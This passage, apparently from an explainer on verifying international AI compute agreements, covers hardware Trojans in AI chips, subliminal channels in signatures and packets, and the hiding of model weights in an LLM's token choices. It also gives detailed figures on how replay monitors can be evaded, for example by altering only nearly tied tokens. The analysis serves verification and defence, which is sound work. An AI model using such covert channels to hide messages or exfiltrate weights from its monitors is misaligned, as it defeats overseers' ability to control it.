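A shielded room, or Faraday cage, blocks radio signals with a continuous metal enclosure. A room that weakens signals by 60 decibels, a factor of a million, would reduce a signal from 1,000 times stronger than the noise to 1,000 times weaker than the noise. A receiver outside would struggle even to detect the frames, so this channel would be practically closed unless someone had hidden a receiver inside the room.

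The room's power and cooling can also carry signals out. Cankaya and colleagues list power-line signals and heat among the channels that remain after a gateway has cleaned a data centre's network traffic. Filters on the power supply would help. Baker and colleagues add that guards should check people leaving a secure facility for storage devices.

If the device has no outside network connection, it can't easily send anything to the inspector. But a monitor has to report eventually, and a Trojan could hide a message in the report.

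### Searching for a hidden circuit

Barbaza and colleagues assume that the victim has only the finished chip, which rules out most ways of finding their Trojan. Functional tests are designed to find circuits activated by rare inputs, but their Trojan was always on. The victim also has no clean chip to compare with the suspect one's power use or radio emissions. Software that traces where secret data flows could find the link between the weight memory and the transmitter, but only with access to the chip's design.

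An agreement could remove that last obstacle by requiring disclosure. But few open designs exist for advanced chips, and *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes open-source hardware as far behind the best closed designs.

The standard way to check a finished chip against its design is to grind it away layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. A 2023 study, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this on four chips with features from 90 to 28 nanometres. One team made small changes, and the other looked for them by comparing the images with the design files. The second team missed changes only in the 28-nanometre chip.

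Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the images with a better method and found all of those changes. But they also found pairs of cells that look the same and do opposite jobs. One cell might pass a signal on unchanged while the other reverses it. The 28-nanometre cell library had five such pairs, the 40- and 90-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none that matched exactly. Sharper or more specialised microscopy might distinguish some of these cells, but it would cost much more. Leaving the lookalike cells out of the design is cheaper, and Dorschel and colleagues found that doing so had a negligible effect on the chip's size and performance.

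Leading AI chips have much finer features than any of these four, and Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for modern chips. Software can help read the images, but *SAMSEM*, which traces the metal wiring, had an error rate of 0.62% on chips it had learned from and, at best, 5.53% on unfamiliar ones. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, even the lower rate would produce a huge number of false alarms for people to check.

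The examination also destroys the chip, so the state can examine only a sample. If a fraction f of the chips contain a Trojan and the state examines k of them at random, its chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose 100 of the state's ten thousand chips, or 1%, have a Trojan. Examining 300 chips gives about a 95% chance of finding one, assuming the microscope always reveals a Trojan. The examination destroys the chips, so at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, the state would lose $9 million worth of hardware. If only ten chips had the Trojan, the same sample would have about a 26% chance of including one. A Trojan in the design itself is easier to sample for because every chip has it. X-rays can examine a chip without destroying it, but Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray methods either need a particle accelerator or give too little detail.

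Matching a chip to its design files proves little if the designer is the suspect. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design is clean and that any tampering happens afterwards, but China's complaint about the H20 was aimed at its designer, Nvidia. If Nvidia had put a backdoor into the design, a chip containing it would still match the files. The state would also have to understand the design well enough to rule out a backdoor. Baker and colleagues suggest mathematically proving that small, critical parts behave correctly and having outside experts try to break them.

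The state might have to destroy fewer chips if its observers watched them being made. The observers could follow the layout file into the foundry and the finished devices out of it. But a foundry can alter the dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor conducts, without visibly changing the transistor's shape. To detect this, observers would have to understand the process almost as well as the people running it, and foundries guard that knowledge closely.

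### The Oxford study

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, April 2026) surveyed these defences for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection. The attacks it considers include malicious purchased blocks, altered dopants and substituted silicon, according to Cankaya and colleagues, and no one can patch these once the chip is in use.

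Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several defences and reserving the strongest assurance for the chips where an attack would do the most harm. They also propose neutral bodies to carry out the checks, and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without revealing trade secrets. A neutral body could have helped in the H20 dispute, since Nvidia would not have had to give its designs to the Chinese government, although the body's checks would still have provided only a degree of confidence.

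### Accelerators and small monitors as things to inspect

These limits matter less for a simple device. The table compares an accelerator with a small external monitor, such as a power sensor. The monitor's price is illustrative.

| | AI accelerator | Small external monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 80 billion transistors in an H100 | Can be very simple |
| Design | One company's trade secret | Both sides can develop and publish it |
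| Manufacturing | Needs the finest features | Can use older, coarser features |
| Secrets inside | Weights, data and code | Power readings only |
| Destroying 300 for examination | $9 million | $60,000 at $200 each |

The designers of a monitor could choose a manufacturing process whose circuits can be read with a microscope, and leave out the lookalike cells. Accelerator designers have little freedom to do the same because their customers are paying for speed. Baker and colleagues point out that tighter security could delay an accelerator or force changes to its supply chain. If a flaw were found later, replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion, whereas monitors could be replaced without replacing the accelerators.

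Monitoring hardware built into the accelerator would give the inspector a direct view of the computation and would be harder for the inspected state to disconnect. But Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that spreading this hardware throughout the chip would make outside audits difficult. They suggest confining it to separate blocks with published designs. The inspected state could then study those blocks, but it would still have to trust the rest of the chip.

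Separate monitoring devices are therefore the better choice for the inspected state. They don't remove any Trojan already in its accelerators, but the state can keep those accelerators in a shielded building because they don't have to send reports to anyone. The state could also use accelerators of its own design, whose reports an inspector would have little reason to trust.

The advantage shrinks as the monitor becomes more capable. A network tap needs fast electronics and handles data passing between chips, which can include parts of the model. Baker and colleagues expect the computers that analyse the readings on site to be even harder to scan fully, and their designs even harder to disclose. Cankaya and colleagues avoid part of the problem with a design that does not require both sides to trust the same processor.

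## Hidden messages inside permitted reports

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, was studying a plan for counting nuclear missiles when he discovered that a device could hide a message in the signature on a correct report.

### A Soviet sensor in an American silo

According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a way in 1978 to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, explains that trucks would move 100 missiles at random among the silos, and observers could not tell whether a truck was carrying one. The Soviets would therefore have had to hit all 1,000 silos to destroy the missiles in a surprise attack.

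The Soviet Union, as the inspector, would have placed a sensor in each American silo to detect whether a missile was present. The sensor would sign a one-bit answer and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station. The Soviets had to be able to check the signature without the Americans being able to forge it.

ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) recounts that experts had already approved the plan when it reached Sandia, which was to help design the hardware. Simmons noticed that the Soviets could build the signing part of the sensor so that the signature carried extra information. Ten bits would have been enough to identify one silo, so 1,000 bits would have located all 100 missiles.

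Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues point out in *The Newton Channel* that even a few hidden bits per report could have revealed a silo's location over time. With two hidden bits in each report, a sensor that stored its silo's identity could have transmitted it in five reports. The Americans could have protected themselves only by moving the missile before the fifth report.

The United States never used the plan, reportedly because it cost too much. According to ScienceBlogs, the National Security Agency accepted the flaw in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice. Some of the history is uncertain. One of the blog's readers suspected that Simmons had confused the Minuteman with the MX Peacekeeper, but the flaw would be the same for either missile. A later missile treaty avoided the flaw by using no sensors, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*. The inspecting side named 20 silos,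 and the other side uncovered them so that the inspectors' satellites could see them.

### How one valid message can carry another

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the simplest case. The inspected state uses a key to decrypt each of the sensor's messages before it leaves and checks that it is exactly what the state expected. Suppose the cipher has two encrypted forms of each message, so that 5183 and 7720 might both decrypt to "missile present". The sensor can then send 5183 to signal a zero and 7720 to signal a one.

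The inspected state and the receiver both decrypt whichever number is sent and find the same correct answer, but the receiver also learns one extra bit from which number arrived. Simmons called this a subliminal channel and showed that detecting it could be as hard as breaking the cipher.

A sender can hide information in a permitted report whenever it can choose among several valid messages. Choosing among n valid messages can convey log₂(n) bits, so two options can convey one bit and 1,024 options can convey 10.

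In the early designs, hiding a message weakened the protection against forgery, because the hidden bits replaced some of the bits that provided it. A 16-bit check that gave up four bits would leave a forger with a 1 in 4,096 chance of guessing correctly, instead of 1 in 65,536. Digital signatures removed this tradeoff, because several kinds contain spare random bits that play no part in preventing forgery.

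### The random number in a signature

Many signature schemes need a new random number for each signature. In the ElGamal scheme, named after its inventor, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s:

r = g^k mod p

s = (M − x × r) / k mod (p − 1)

Here M is the message written as a number, x is the signer's secret key, k is the random number, and p and g are public. "Mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. The division in the second line means finding the s for which k × s leaves the same remainder as M − x × r.

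Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long, but the principle is the same with small ones. Let p be 23, g be 5, the secret key x be 6 and the message M be 9. If the device picks k = 3, the signature is (10, 5). If it picks k = 7, the signature is (17, 15). Both signatures are valid for the same message. A device could therefore choose k so that r is even to signal a zero and odd to signal a one, and r would still look random, as an observer expects.

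To hide ten bits, the device tries different values of k until ten agreed bits of r match the secret. Anderson and colleagues estimate that this takes about a thousand tries. Each additional bit doubles the number of tries, so this method suits short messages.

A receiver that knows the secret key can get far more, because it can solve the second equation for k, which lets the device use all of k as the message. In the small example, a receiver that knows x = 6 can calculate from the signature (17, 15) that k was 7. By 1998, Simmons had estimated that the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits per signature. A manufacturer that secretly kept a copy of each chip's signing key could read this much from every report.

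The same manufacturer could also forge reports. Simmons noted in *A Secure Subliminal Channel (?)* that in every such scheme devised until then, whoever could read the hidden message could also sign in the sender's name. An inspected state would then face both theft and false evidence of a violation. To prevent forgery, Simmons's 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* proposed chaining together authentication steps from each party. Each party had to trust only the part it had supplied, and nobody could forge a report without the cooperation of all the others.

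Anderson and colleagues found that, for some choices of the public number p, an ElGamal signature can carry a large hidden message even if the signer gives away only part of the key. The US government's Digital Signature Algorithm avoids this weakness, but it still uses a random k. An inspected state should therefore be wary of letting the inspector pick the signature scheme or its settings.

Where hidden messages are unacceptable, *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a completely deterministic signature scheme, such as RSA. Each message then has only one valid signature, so the device cannot hide information in its choice of signature. The rest of the report may still contain choices that the device could use to hide information.

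### Eight bits from each of 100,000 chips

If 100,000 chips each sent one report an hour with 8 bits hidden in it, together they would leak 800,000 bits an hour. The Trojan that Barbaza and colleagues built hid the same amount in each Wi-Fi frame. The table also shows the leak possible if the receiver knew the signing keys and each report hid 200 bits.

| Secret | 8 hidden bits per report | 200 hidden bits per report |
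|---|---|---|
| 1 TB model | 1,140 years | 46 years |
| 100 MB private adapter | 42 days | 40 hours |
| 10 kB description of an algorithm | 6 minutes | 14 seconds |

The chips would need access to the secret and would have to divide it among themselves, which chips that already exchange data during training could do. Even so, the table shows why a state can't judge a report's risk by its length. A large fleet whose chips each send only a signed yes or no every hour could leak an algorithm within a few hours.

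### Other choices a sender can make

A report travels through a network as packets, small units of data that each have a header with delivery information. The sender controls many details of these packets and some of the figures in the report, and could hide a message in any of them. Cankaya and colleagues examined most of these methods while designing a gateway to stop a cheating state from using them, but a malicious chip could use them too.

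| What the sender can vary | How it can carry a message | Possible capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Send a chosen number of packets in each hundredth of a second | Up to 19 bits each time on a fast link |
| Packet order | Send packets from separate connections in a chosen sequence | Almost 22 bits for ten packets |
| Padding | Fill the spare bytes of a short packet with data instead of zeros | 8 bits per byte |
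| Free header fields | Choose a connection's starting number instead of drawing it at random | 32 bits per connection |
| Sensor noise | Set the last digit of a power or temperature reading | About 3 bits per reading |
| Feigned faults | Break off an answer at a chosen word and blame the hardware | 13 bits per fault |

Packet order could hide the most information of these, because the number of possible orders grows extremely quickly with the number of packets. Ten packets can leave in about 3.6 million orders, and a large data centre sends millions of packets a second.

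Sensor noise poses a different problem. If a chip's power draw varies by a watt from moment to moment, nobody can prove that the last digit of "412.7 watts" is false, so that digit could carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues leave this to the agreement, which can limit how many such readings go outside the building.

Feigned faults leak data slowly but are hard to eliminate, since real hardware does fail. Cankaya and colleagues based their estimate of about 1 kbit a day on Meta's training of Llama 3, during which there was roughly one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day, so that number would look normal. If each failure interrupts an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the stopping point can carry 13 bits, which adds up to roughly 1,250 bits a day.

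### The choices in a model's answers

A data centre that serves a model to the public can hide far more data in the model's answers than in any inspection report. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A malicious server can instead pick tokens that encode hidden data. If "quick" and "fast" are equally likely, it can write "quick" for a zero and "fast" for a one. An accomplice posing as a customer can recover the bits from the answer, which looks like ordinary text to any other reader.

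A filter that flags improbable text would stop a server that printed the weights as long strings of digits, but not one that hid them in its choice of plausible words. Mathematical proofs that the model ran correctly would be a much stronger defense, but for models the size of LLaMA-2 they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

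They proposed replaying a sample of the answers. The server's random picks come from a seed, a starting number from which a computer generates a repeatable sequence. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick almost the same tokens. The check works as follows:

1. The computer that passes messages between customers and the server records each prompt, answer and seed in a log that nobody can alter.
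2. An isolated verification server selects some of these records at random. The inference server cannot know which ones.
3. The verification server runs each selected prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model, and works out which token the seed should have produced at every position.
4. It flags tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to produce from that seed.

Step 3 is typically three to ten times faster than generating the answer, because the verification server already has the whole text and can process all the token positions at once instead of writing one token at a time.

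Honest servers also fail an exact comparison. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order on a GPU can depend on how many customers' requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The check has to tolerate these mismatches, and a thief can hide data among them.

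Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the information that unchecked answers could carry, while flagging 0.01% of legitimate tokens. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of outgoing traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Stealing a 100 MB adapter would still take only about half an hour.

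These limits hold only if the attacker has no other way to get data out of the building, the log and the verification server can be trusted, and every answer belongs to a recorded prompt. The method also cannot prevent leakage if the model's intended outputs reveal its weights, because a correct replay would produce the same outputs.

### The estimate of 40 megabits per second

Cankaya and colleagues used this result to estimate the leak from a very large data centre. Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses from 151,936 possible tokens, so a completely free choice carries about 17 bits. Half a percent of that is a little under 0.1 bits per token. They then assumed 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

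200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40,000,000 bits per second

At 40 Mbit/s, a 1 TB model would leak in about 2.3 days, even though the replay check applied to every answer. A 100 MB adapter would take 20 seconds.

The gap between three days and 200 days comes from the amount of text. The three-day estimate assumes that the whole data centre answers customers at full speed all the time, which would produce about 35 trillion tokens a day. At roughly four bytes per token, that is nearly 140 times the 1 TB of text a day that the post on text compression estimated for OpenAI. At OpenAI's estimated volume, leaking 1 TB at 0.1 bits per token would take most of a year. The 40 Mbit/s figure is therefore a worst case, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. The thief would also have to control and collect every answer.

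A newer experiment suggests that a careful thief might have to leak more slowly than 0.1 bits per token. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) first measured how often honest servers' output differed from the replay. On four models, 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one difference. Most differences occurred where two tokens were nearly tied.

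The monitor combines evidence from many answers into a score that starts at 1, rises when suspicious differences are more frequent than normal and falls otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts and equipment remain similar to those used for calibration.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried two kinds of thief:

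- **Without the seed**, the thief could not tell which token the replay would expect. It hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, and the monitor caught it every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers.
- **With the seed**, the thief could change only tokens that were nearly tied, where honest servers also differ. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it hid 0.03 bits per token and the monitor never caught it within 250 answers. On Qwen3-32B, whose honest answers varied less, the monitor always caught it at a slightly lower rate.

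In the worst-case data centre, 0.03 bits per token would amount to 12 Mbit/s, enough to carry 1 TB in about eight days. This figure is a demonstration rather than a limit, because longer monitoring might catch such a thief and a cleverer thief might do better.

The experiment also exposed a practical weakness in the earlier method. Rinberg and colleagues classified individual tokens but did not specify how to combine the results. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the method to raise an alarm at the first token it classified as dangerous, it falsely flagged nearly every series of honest answers and never detected the thief without the seed.

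### Who could use this channel

A thief needs control of the chips or software that choose the tokens, and someone outside to receive the answers. The manufacturer could gain that control through a hidden circuit or firmware that it signs, and an intruder could gain it by taking over the servers. Anyone can receive answers by opening a customer account. A separate power sensor could not leak data through this channel, because it does not influence the model's answers.

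A model that serves only a closed military network is much harder to steal from in this way, because no accomplice can read its answers. A commercial model in the same building might still leak the military secrets if the chips that run it can access them.

The inspected state could also send hidden messages itself. If it had secretly trained a prohibited model, it could hide that model's weights in the answers of a permitted one and send them past the inspector's network tap. Both sides of an agreement therefore have a reason to want this channel closed, which is unusual for a measure an inspected state might be asked to accept.

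The state can run the replay check itself without showing the inspector any prompts, answers or weights. But if the verification server uses chips from the suspected manufacturer, those chips could contain the same hidden circuit and approve the altered tokens. Chips from another maker would remove that risk, but they round numbers differently, so the check would have to allow more mismatches that aren't caused by tampering.

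### Deterministic inference

A thief can hide data in outputs that pass the replay check only because honest servers sometimes produce different tokens from the same model, prompt and seed. If they always produced the same tokens, each answer would have one correct version, just as each message has only one RSA signature, and a single different token would prove that something was wrong.

Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems can already do this when the hardware, software and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stay fixed. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software for its V4 model that gives the same result however requests are batched, reportedly with little loss of speed. This is evidence that exact repeatability can work for a leading model in commercial use.

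For an exact replay, the state would have to log the prompt and seed, which requests the GPU processed together, the versions of its low-level programs, and how the operator had divided the model among chips. The checker could then repeat the work on identical hardware with tightly controlled connections, or emulate that hardware in ordinary software. Emulation would help a state that distrusts the manufacturer, because it could run on another company's chips. So far, researchers have accurately emulated individual parts of a GPU, but not a complete system.

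Cankaya and colleagues also suggest having a device at the exit, rather than the server, choose each token. The server would send the device about 50 candidate tokens with their scores. The device would add a little noise to the scores to hide the rounding differences, then pick one token. They estimate that this would lengthen the time per token by less than 0.02%.

Exact repeatability would not help if the server could choose the seed, because that choice would carry a message just as the choice of k does in a signature. The seed has to come from a source the server doesn't control. The check must also cover enough answers. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

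It also would not stop hidden messages travelling inwards, because customers can write whatever they like in their prompts. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem for future work. A hostile government could put the trigger for a hidden kill switch in an ordinary-looking question, and every token of the model's answer could still be correct.

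## Limiting and checking what a monitoring device may send

To guard against hidden messages, an inspected state can remove the choices a device needs to hide them, and compare what the device sends with the state's own calculation of what it should have sent. Checking reports for errors won't protect the state, because a correct report can contain a hidden message.

### Rules for a narrow reporting channel

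Suppose an inspector wants to use a power monitor to check that a data centre stays below an agreed limit. The state could accept the monitor on condition that it sends one report a day, at noon, and that the report is always "below", "above" or "fault". This approach, called bandwidth-limited reporting, combines several rules, each of which removes a different way to hide a message.

| Rule | What it removes | What a malicious device could still do |
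|---|---|---|
| Fixed format, with every answer from an agreed list | Free text, spare fields and the noisy last digits of readings | Give a false answer |
| Fixed length | Messages in a report's size or padding | Choose among valid reports of that length |
| Fixed schedule | Messages in the number of reports | Leave a report out |
| Signatures with no free choice | Messages in a signature's random number | Produce an invalid signature |
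| A delay that the state controls | Messages in the exact timing of a report | Fail to deliver a report in time |
| An air gap, with results carried out by hand | Network connections to the outside | Signal by radio or through the power supply |

A monitor that sends one of three possible reports each day could leak at most 1.6 bits a day, or about 580 bits a year. At that rate, a 10 kB description of an algorithm would take 138 years to leak, but a 36-bit location would take only 23 days. Even the shorter leak would be conspicuous, because a monitor using all three reports as a code would send "above" or "fault" on about two days in three, and the state would know that the site had been within its limit.

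Faults are harder to judge because equipment also fails by accident. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that a device can leak one bit by causing a fault on purpose. The two sides would therefore agree on a maximum fault rate and investigate if the device exceeded it. A fault can carry more than one bit if the device controls which report it affects. If the agreement allows one fault a month, a device that reports daily can fail on any one of 30 days or not at all, which conveys about 5 bits, and one that reports hourly can convey more than 9.

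RSA signatures satisfy the signature rule because each message has only one valid signature. *True2F* (2018), a paper on login tokens that their maker might have backdoored, offers an alternative for schemes that need a random number. The token and a program on the user's side produce each signature together, so the token cannot hide secrets in it. The program learns only the signature, so it cannot forge others later. An inspected state could run such a program beside an inspector's device.

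*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype in which an AI auditor reads private files inside a protected area of a processor and answers an outsider's questions about them. A filter blocks every reply except "true", "false", "unsure" and "error". Each reply therefore carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. The paper also suggests making every reply take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but the prototype does not include this.

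Such a limit protects a short secret only if it applies to the total across all sessions. Otherwise, an outsider could ask whether the first bit of a secret key is a one, then the second, and so on. At 40 questions a session, the outsider would have a whole 256-bit key by the seventh session.

The air gap matters because encryption and filtering can't control a message that bypasses them. *Access Control Encryption* (2016) says that in computer networks generally, no cryptographic method can stop a malicious sender unless someone controls the communication lines. For the power monitor, an official from each side could read the day's word from a small screen and record it on paper. That would be practical for one word a day, but not for a device that reports on millions of packets a second.

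Scher and Thiergart describe a cap on the AI chips' own connections instead of on the inspector's reports. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to anything else. If each chip generated 2,000 tokens a second, the group would need to send out about half a megabyte a second. At that speed, sending the 28 gigabytes needed for a single step in the earlier training example would take about 15 hours. The chips could still serve users but could not usefully join a large training run elsewhere. This cap restricts the inspected state, but it would also slow anyone trying to steal data from the chips.

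### The Secure Gateway Device

An inspector who wants evidence that a data centre did only its declared work needs more than a daily word about power. Cankaya and colleagues designed a network tap, the Secure Gateway Device, to help provide that evidence. It is mainly meant to stop the data centre's operator from hiding work from the inspector and smuggling out the results. Some parts also protect the operator, which under a treaty would be the inspected state or a company in its territory.

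All traffic between the data centre and the outside world has to pass through the device, and a large site would probably need several. The device sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts internet traffic, so it handles readable prompts and answers. If the data centre also encrypts its internal traffic, the device records the encrypted version and the state keeps the keys for later checks.

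#### Rewriting the headers

Each packet passes through an active warden, which rewrites messages as well as reading them. The name goes back to a puzzle that Simmons published in 1984, in which two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden reads.

In a data centre, the warden rewrites the parts of a packet's header that the sender could choose freely. One such part is the port number, which a customer's computer picks when it opens a connection and which directs replies to the right program. The computer could pick 5000 to signal a zero and 5001 to signal a one. At 1,000 connections a second, this would carry roughly 10 MB a day into the data centre, more than enough to trigger a hidden kill switch. A server that opens a connection out of the data centre typically picks from about 28,000 port numbers, so each choice can carry almost 15 bits out.

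The warden replaces the chosen port with a random one and records both so that it can restore the original port in the replies. It also replaces a connection's starting sequence number with a random one. If a server starts at 5,000 and the warden changes this to 8,300, the warden must add 3,300 to every later sequence number the server sends in that connection and subtract 3,300 from the acknowledgement numbers that come back. The connection doesn't depend on the contents of padding, so the warden sets padding to zero.

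#### Random numbers that neither side controls

The warden can't set the starting numbers to zero as well, because attackers can hijack connections whose numbers they can predict. But whoever supplied the random replacements could choose them to carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues therefore use a coin-flip protocol:

1. The state's device and the inspector's device each pick a random number and send the other a commitment to it.
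2. Once both commitments have arrived, each device reveals its number and checks the other's against the commitment.
3. Both devices combine the numbers bit by bit, writing a one where the bits differ and a zero where they match. If the state picked 1011 and the inspector picked 0110, the result is 1101.

Neither side can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. The result is random even if only one of the two numbers is random. The devices prepare these results in bulk, and the warden has to use them in strict order, so both sides can check that each header contains the right one. The device that reveals its number second could see an unwelcome result and pretend to break down, so the limit on faults has to apply here too.

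#### Releasing packets on a schedule

The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which hides the exact moment at which a chip sent each one. A sender can still vary how many packets it puts into each period. On a 100 Gbit/s link, a 10-millisecond window has room for up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes, so the count can convey:

log₂(625,000) ≈ 19 bits

At 100 windows a second, this channel could carry about 1,900 bits per second. A 1 TB model would take more than a century to leak, but a 10 kB description of an algorithm would take 42 seconds. The warden could close most of the channel by giving each connection a fixed number of packets per window and putting the connections in a set order. The sender could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

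Feigned hardware failures would still leak about 1 kbit a day. The inspector could look for suspicious failure rates in the recorded traffic. The warden could also interrupt some answers itself, so that an outside accomplice could not tell which interruptions carried a message. Honest customers would then lose some answers.

### Hashes that the state can predict

The gateway hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the inspector, over a separate optical fibre. The processor that computes the hashes belongs to the inspector and has access to the state's traffic, so the state needs to know that nothing except hashes travels down that fibre.

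A cap on the fibre's data rate would give little protection. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, 100,000 GPUs generate 200 million tokens a second and the device produces a 256-bit hash for each. That comes to 51 Gbit/s, enough to carry a 1 TB model in under three minutes. Hashing 100 packets at a time would reduce the rate to about 0.5 Gbit/s, but that could still carry the model in a little over four hours.

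A passive optical splitter lets the state check that the processor isn't hiding data in the hashes it sends to the inspector. The splitter is a piece of glass that divides the light in one fibre between two others, one leading to the inspector and one to the state, so both receive the same bits. The state also has its own copy of the traffic, from which it can calculate the only correct value of each hash. If the processor changed even one bit to carry a message, the hash would no longer match the state's calculation.

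The simplest splitters are fibres with their glass cores fused together. They contain no electronics, so Cankaya expects that both sides could inspect them with a microscope or remove one at short notice for laboratory tests. Light can generally pass through a splitter in both directions, according to the Fiber Optic Association's guide *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices*. The gateway therefore also needs optical isolators, which let light through one way only. For one-way links, Cankaya would also use a sender with no light detector and a receiver with no laser.

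A malicious processor might still send correct hashes but hide a message in their timing or in the colour of the light, which the state's receiver might not register. The hashes therefore pass through a relay that the state controls. The relay converts the light into an electrical signal, then produces new light on its own schedule, so it passes on only the bits. The device doesn't send a timestamp with each hash, because the last digits could hold a message. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive.

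The state could use the relay to alter the hashes, so another splitter after the relay sends a copy back to the inspector's processor. The processor compares this copy with what it originally sent, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

A splitter alone reveals a leak only after it has happened. The state could prevent the leak if its relay held each hash until the state's own calculation matched. A malicious processor could then send a message only through the pattern of missing hashes, which the limit on faults would restrict.

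| Part of the gateway | How it protects the inspector | How it protects the inspected state |
|---|---|---|
| Active warden | Stops the operator from hiding results in headers and timing | Stops a manufacturer's malicious chip from doing the same |
| Coin flip | Stops the state from choosing the random numbers | Stops the inspector from choosing them |
| Hashing | Prevents later changes to the records | Keeps readable traffic away from the inspector |
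| State's splitter and relay | Little or no protection | Expose altered hashes and remove other signals |
| Inspector's splitter after the relay | Exposes any change the state makes to the hashes | Little or no protection |

#### What correct hashes can reveal

Because the hashes are unsalted, an inspector might be able to guess what data was hashed if the device hashed very little at a time. A packet with one token has only about 200,000 possible contents, apart from details such as the time. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could make about 5 × 10^20 guesses in a month, enough to try every sequence of three tokens or most plausible sequences of up to six. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing about 100 packets together.

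The number of hashes could also reveal how busy the data centre was, so the state could ask for one hash per fixed period, as with daily commitments to a usage log.

To answer later challenges, the state has to keep the readable data behind the hashes. In the worst case, a year of records would fill 1,260 petabytes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and expect better storage methods to reduce this greatly. The archive's contents may be a more serious problem for the inspected state than its cost, because they would include everything its users had asked and every answer they had received. An intruder who gained access to the archive could read those secrets without using a covert channel.

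### Why 3,200 challenges can be enough

The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the state to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which replays the work without showing it to the inspector. Suppose the state has misreported 0.1% of its records. As with a sample of chips, the inspector needs to find only one. The chance that 3,200 random challenges all land on honest records is:

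0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.04

The inspector therefore has about a 96% chance of picking at least one false record. The chance would be 26% with 300 challenges and 63% with 1,000.

The result doesn't depend on how many records exist, as long as they far outnumber the challenges. Cankaya estimates that a fleet of 200,000 GPUs might handle 17 billion requests a day. If each request made one record, 3,200 challenges would cover about one record in five million, so very little of the state's data would have to enter the facility.

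The calculation assumes that the facility recognises every false record it receives. If cheating were rarer, with only one record in a million false, that fleet would still handle 17,000 misreported requests a day, but 3,200 challenges would have only a 0.3% chance of catching one. The selection also has to be random. An inspector who could choose freely might repeatedly send the most sensitive records into the facility, so the state could ask to choose the records by coin flip.

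### What nobody has tested

Nobody has yet built and tested the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 Mbit/s, whereas one link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 Gbit/s, about 2,500 times as much. They expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Several of the parts already exist. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a programmable network switch, and it could handle 100 Gbit/s links. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a version built on a simpler reconfigurable chip, which is harder to sabotage during manufacture, but nobody has made one. Engineers also have to show that passive splitters work at the speed of a data centre's fastest internal links, and find a safe way to install and power the taps.

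It is also unclear what should happen when the two sides' processors disagree. A mismatched hash could come from sabotage, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The inspector needs an alarm that the state can't silence, while the state needs assurance that a fault won't count as proof of cheating. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

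Even a perfect gateway would leave the hidden channel in a model's answers, although exact replay, as in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), might eventually close it. The design also assumes that no signals leave the building by another route. Security specialists have not yet tried to break the whole system, and the results of such a test would be much better evidence than the record of its separate parts.

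### Small messages can matter most

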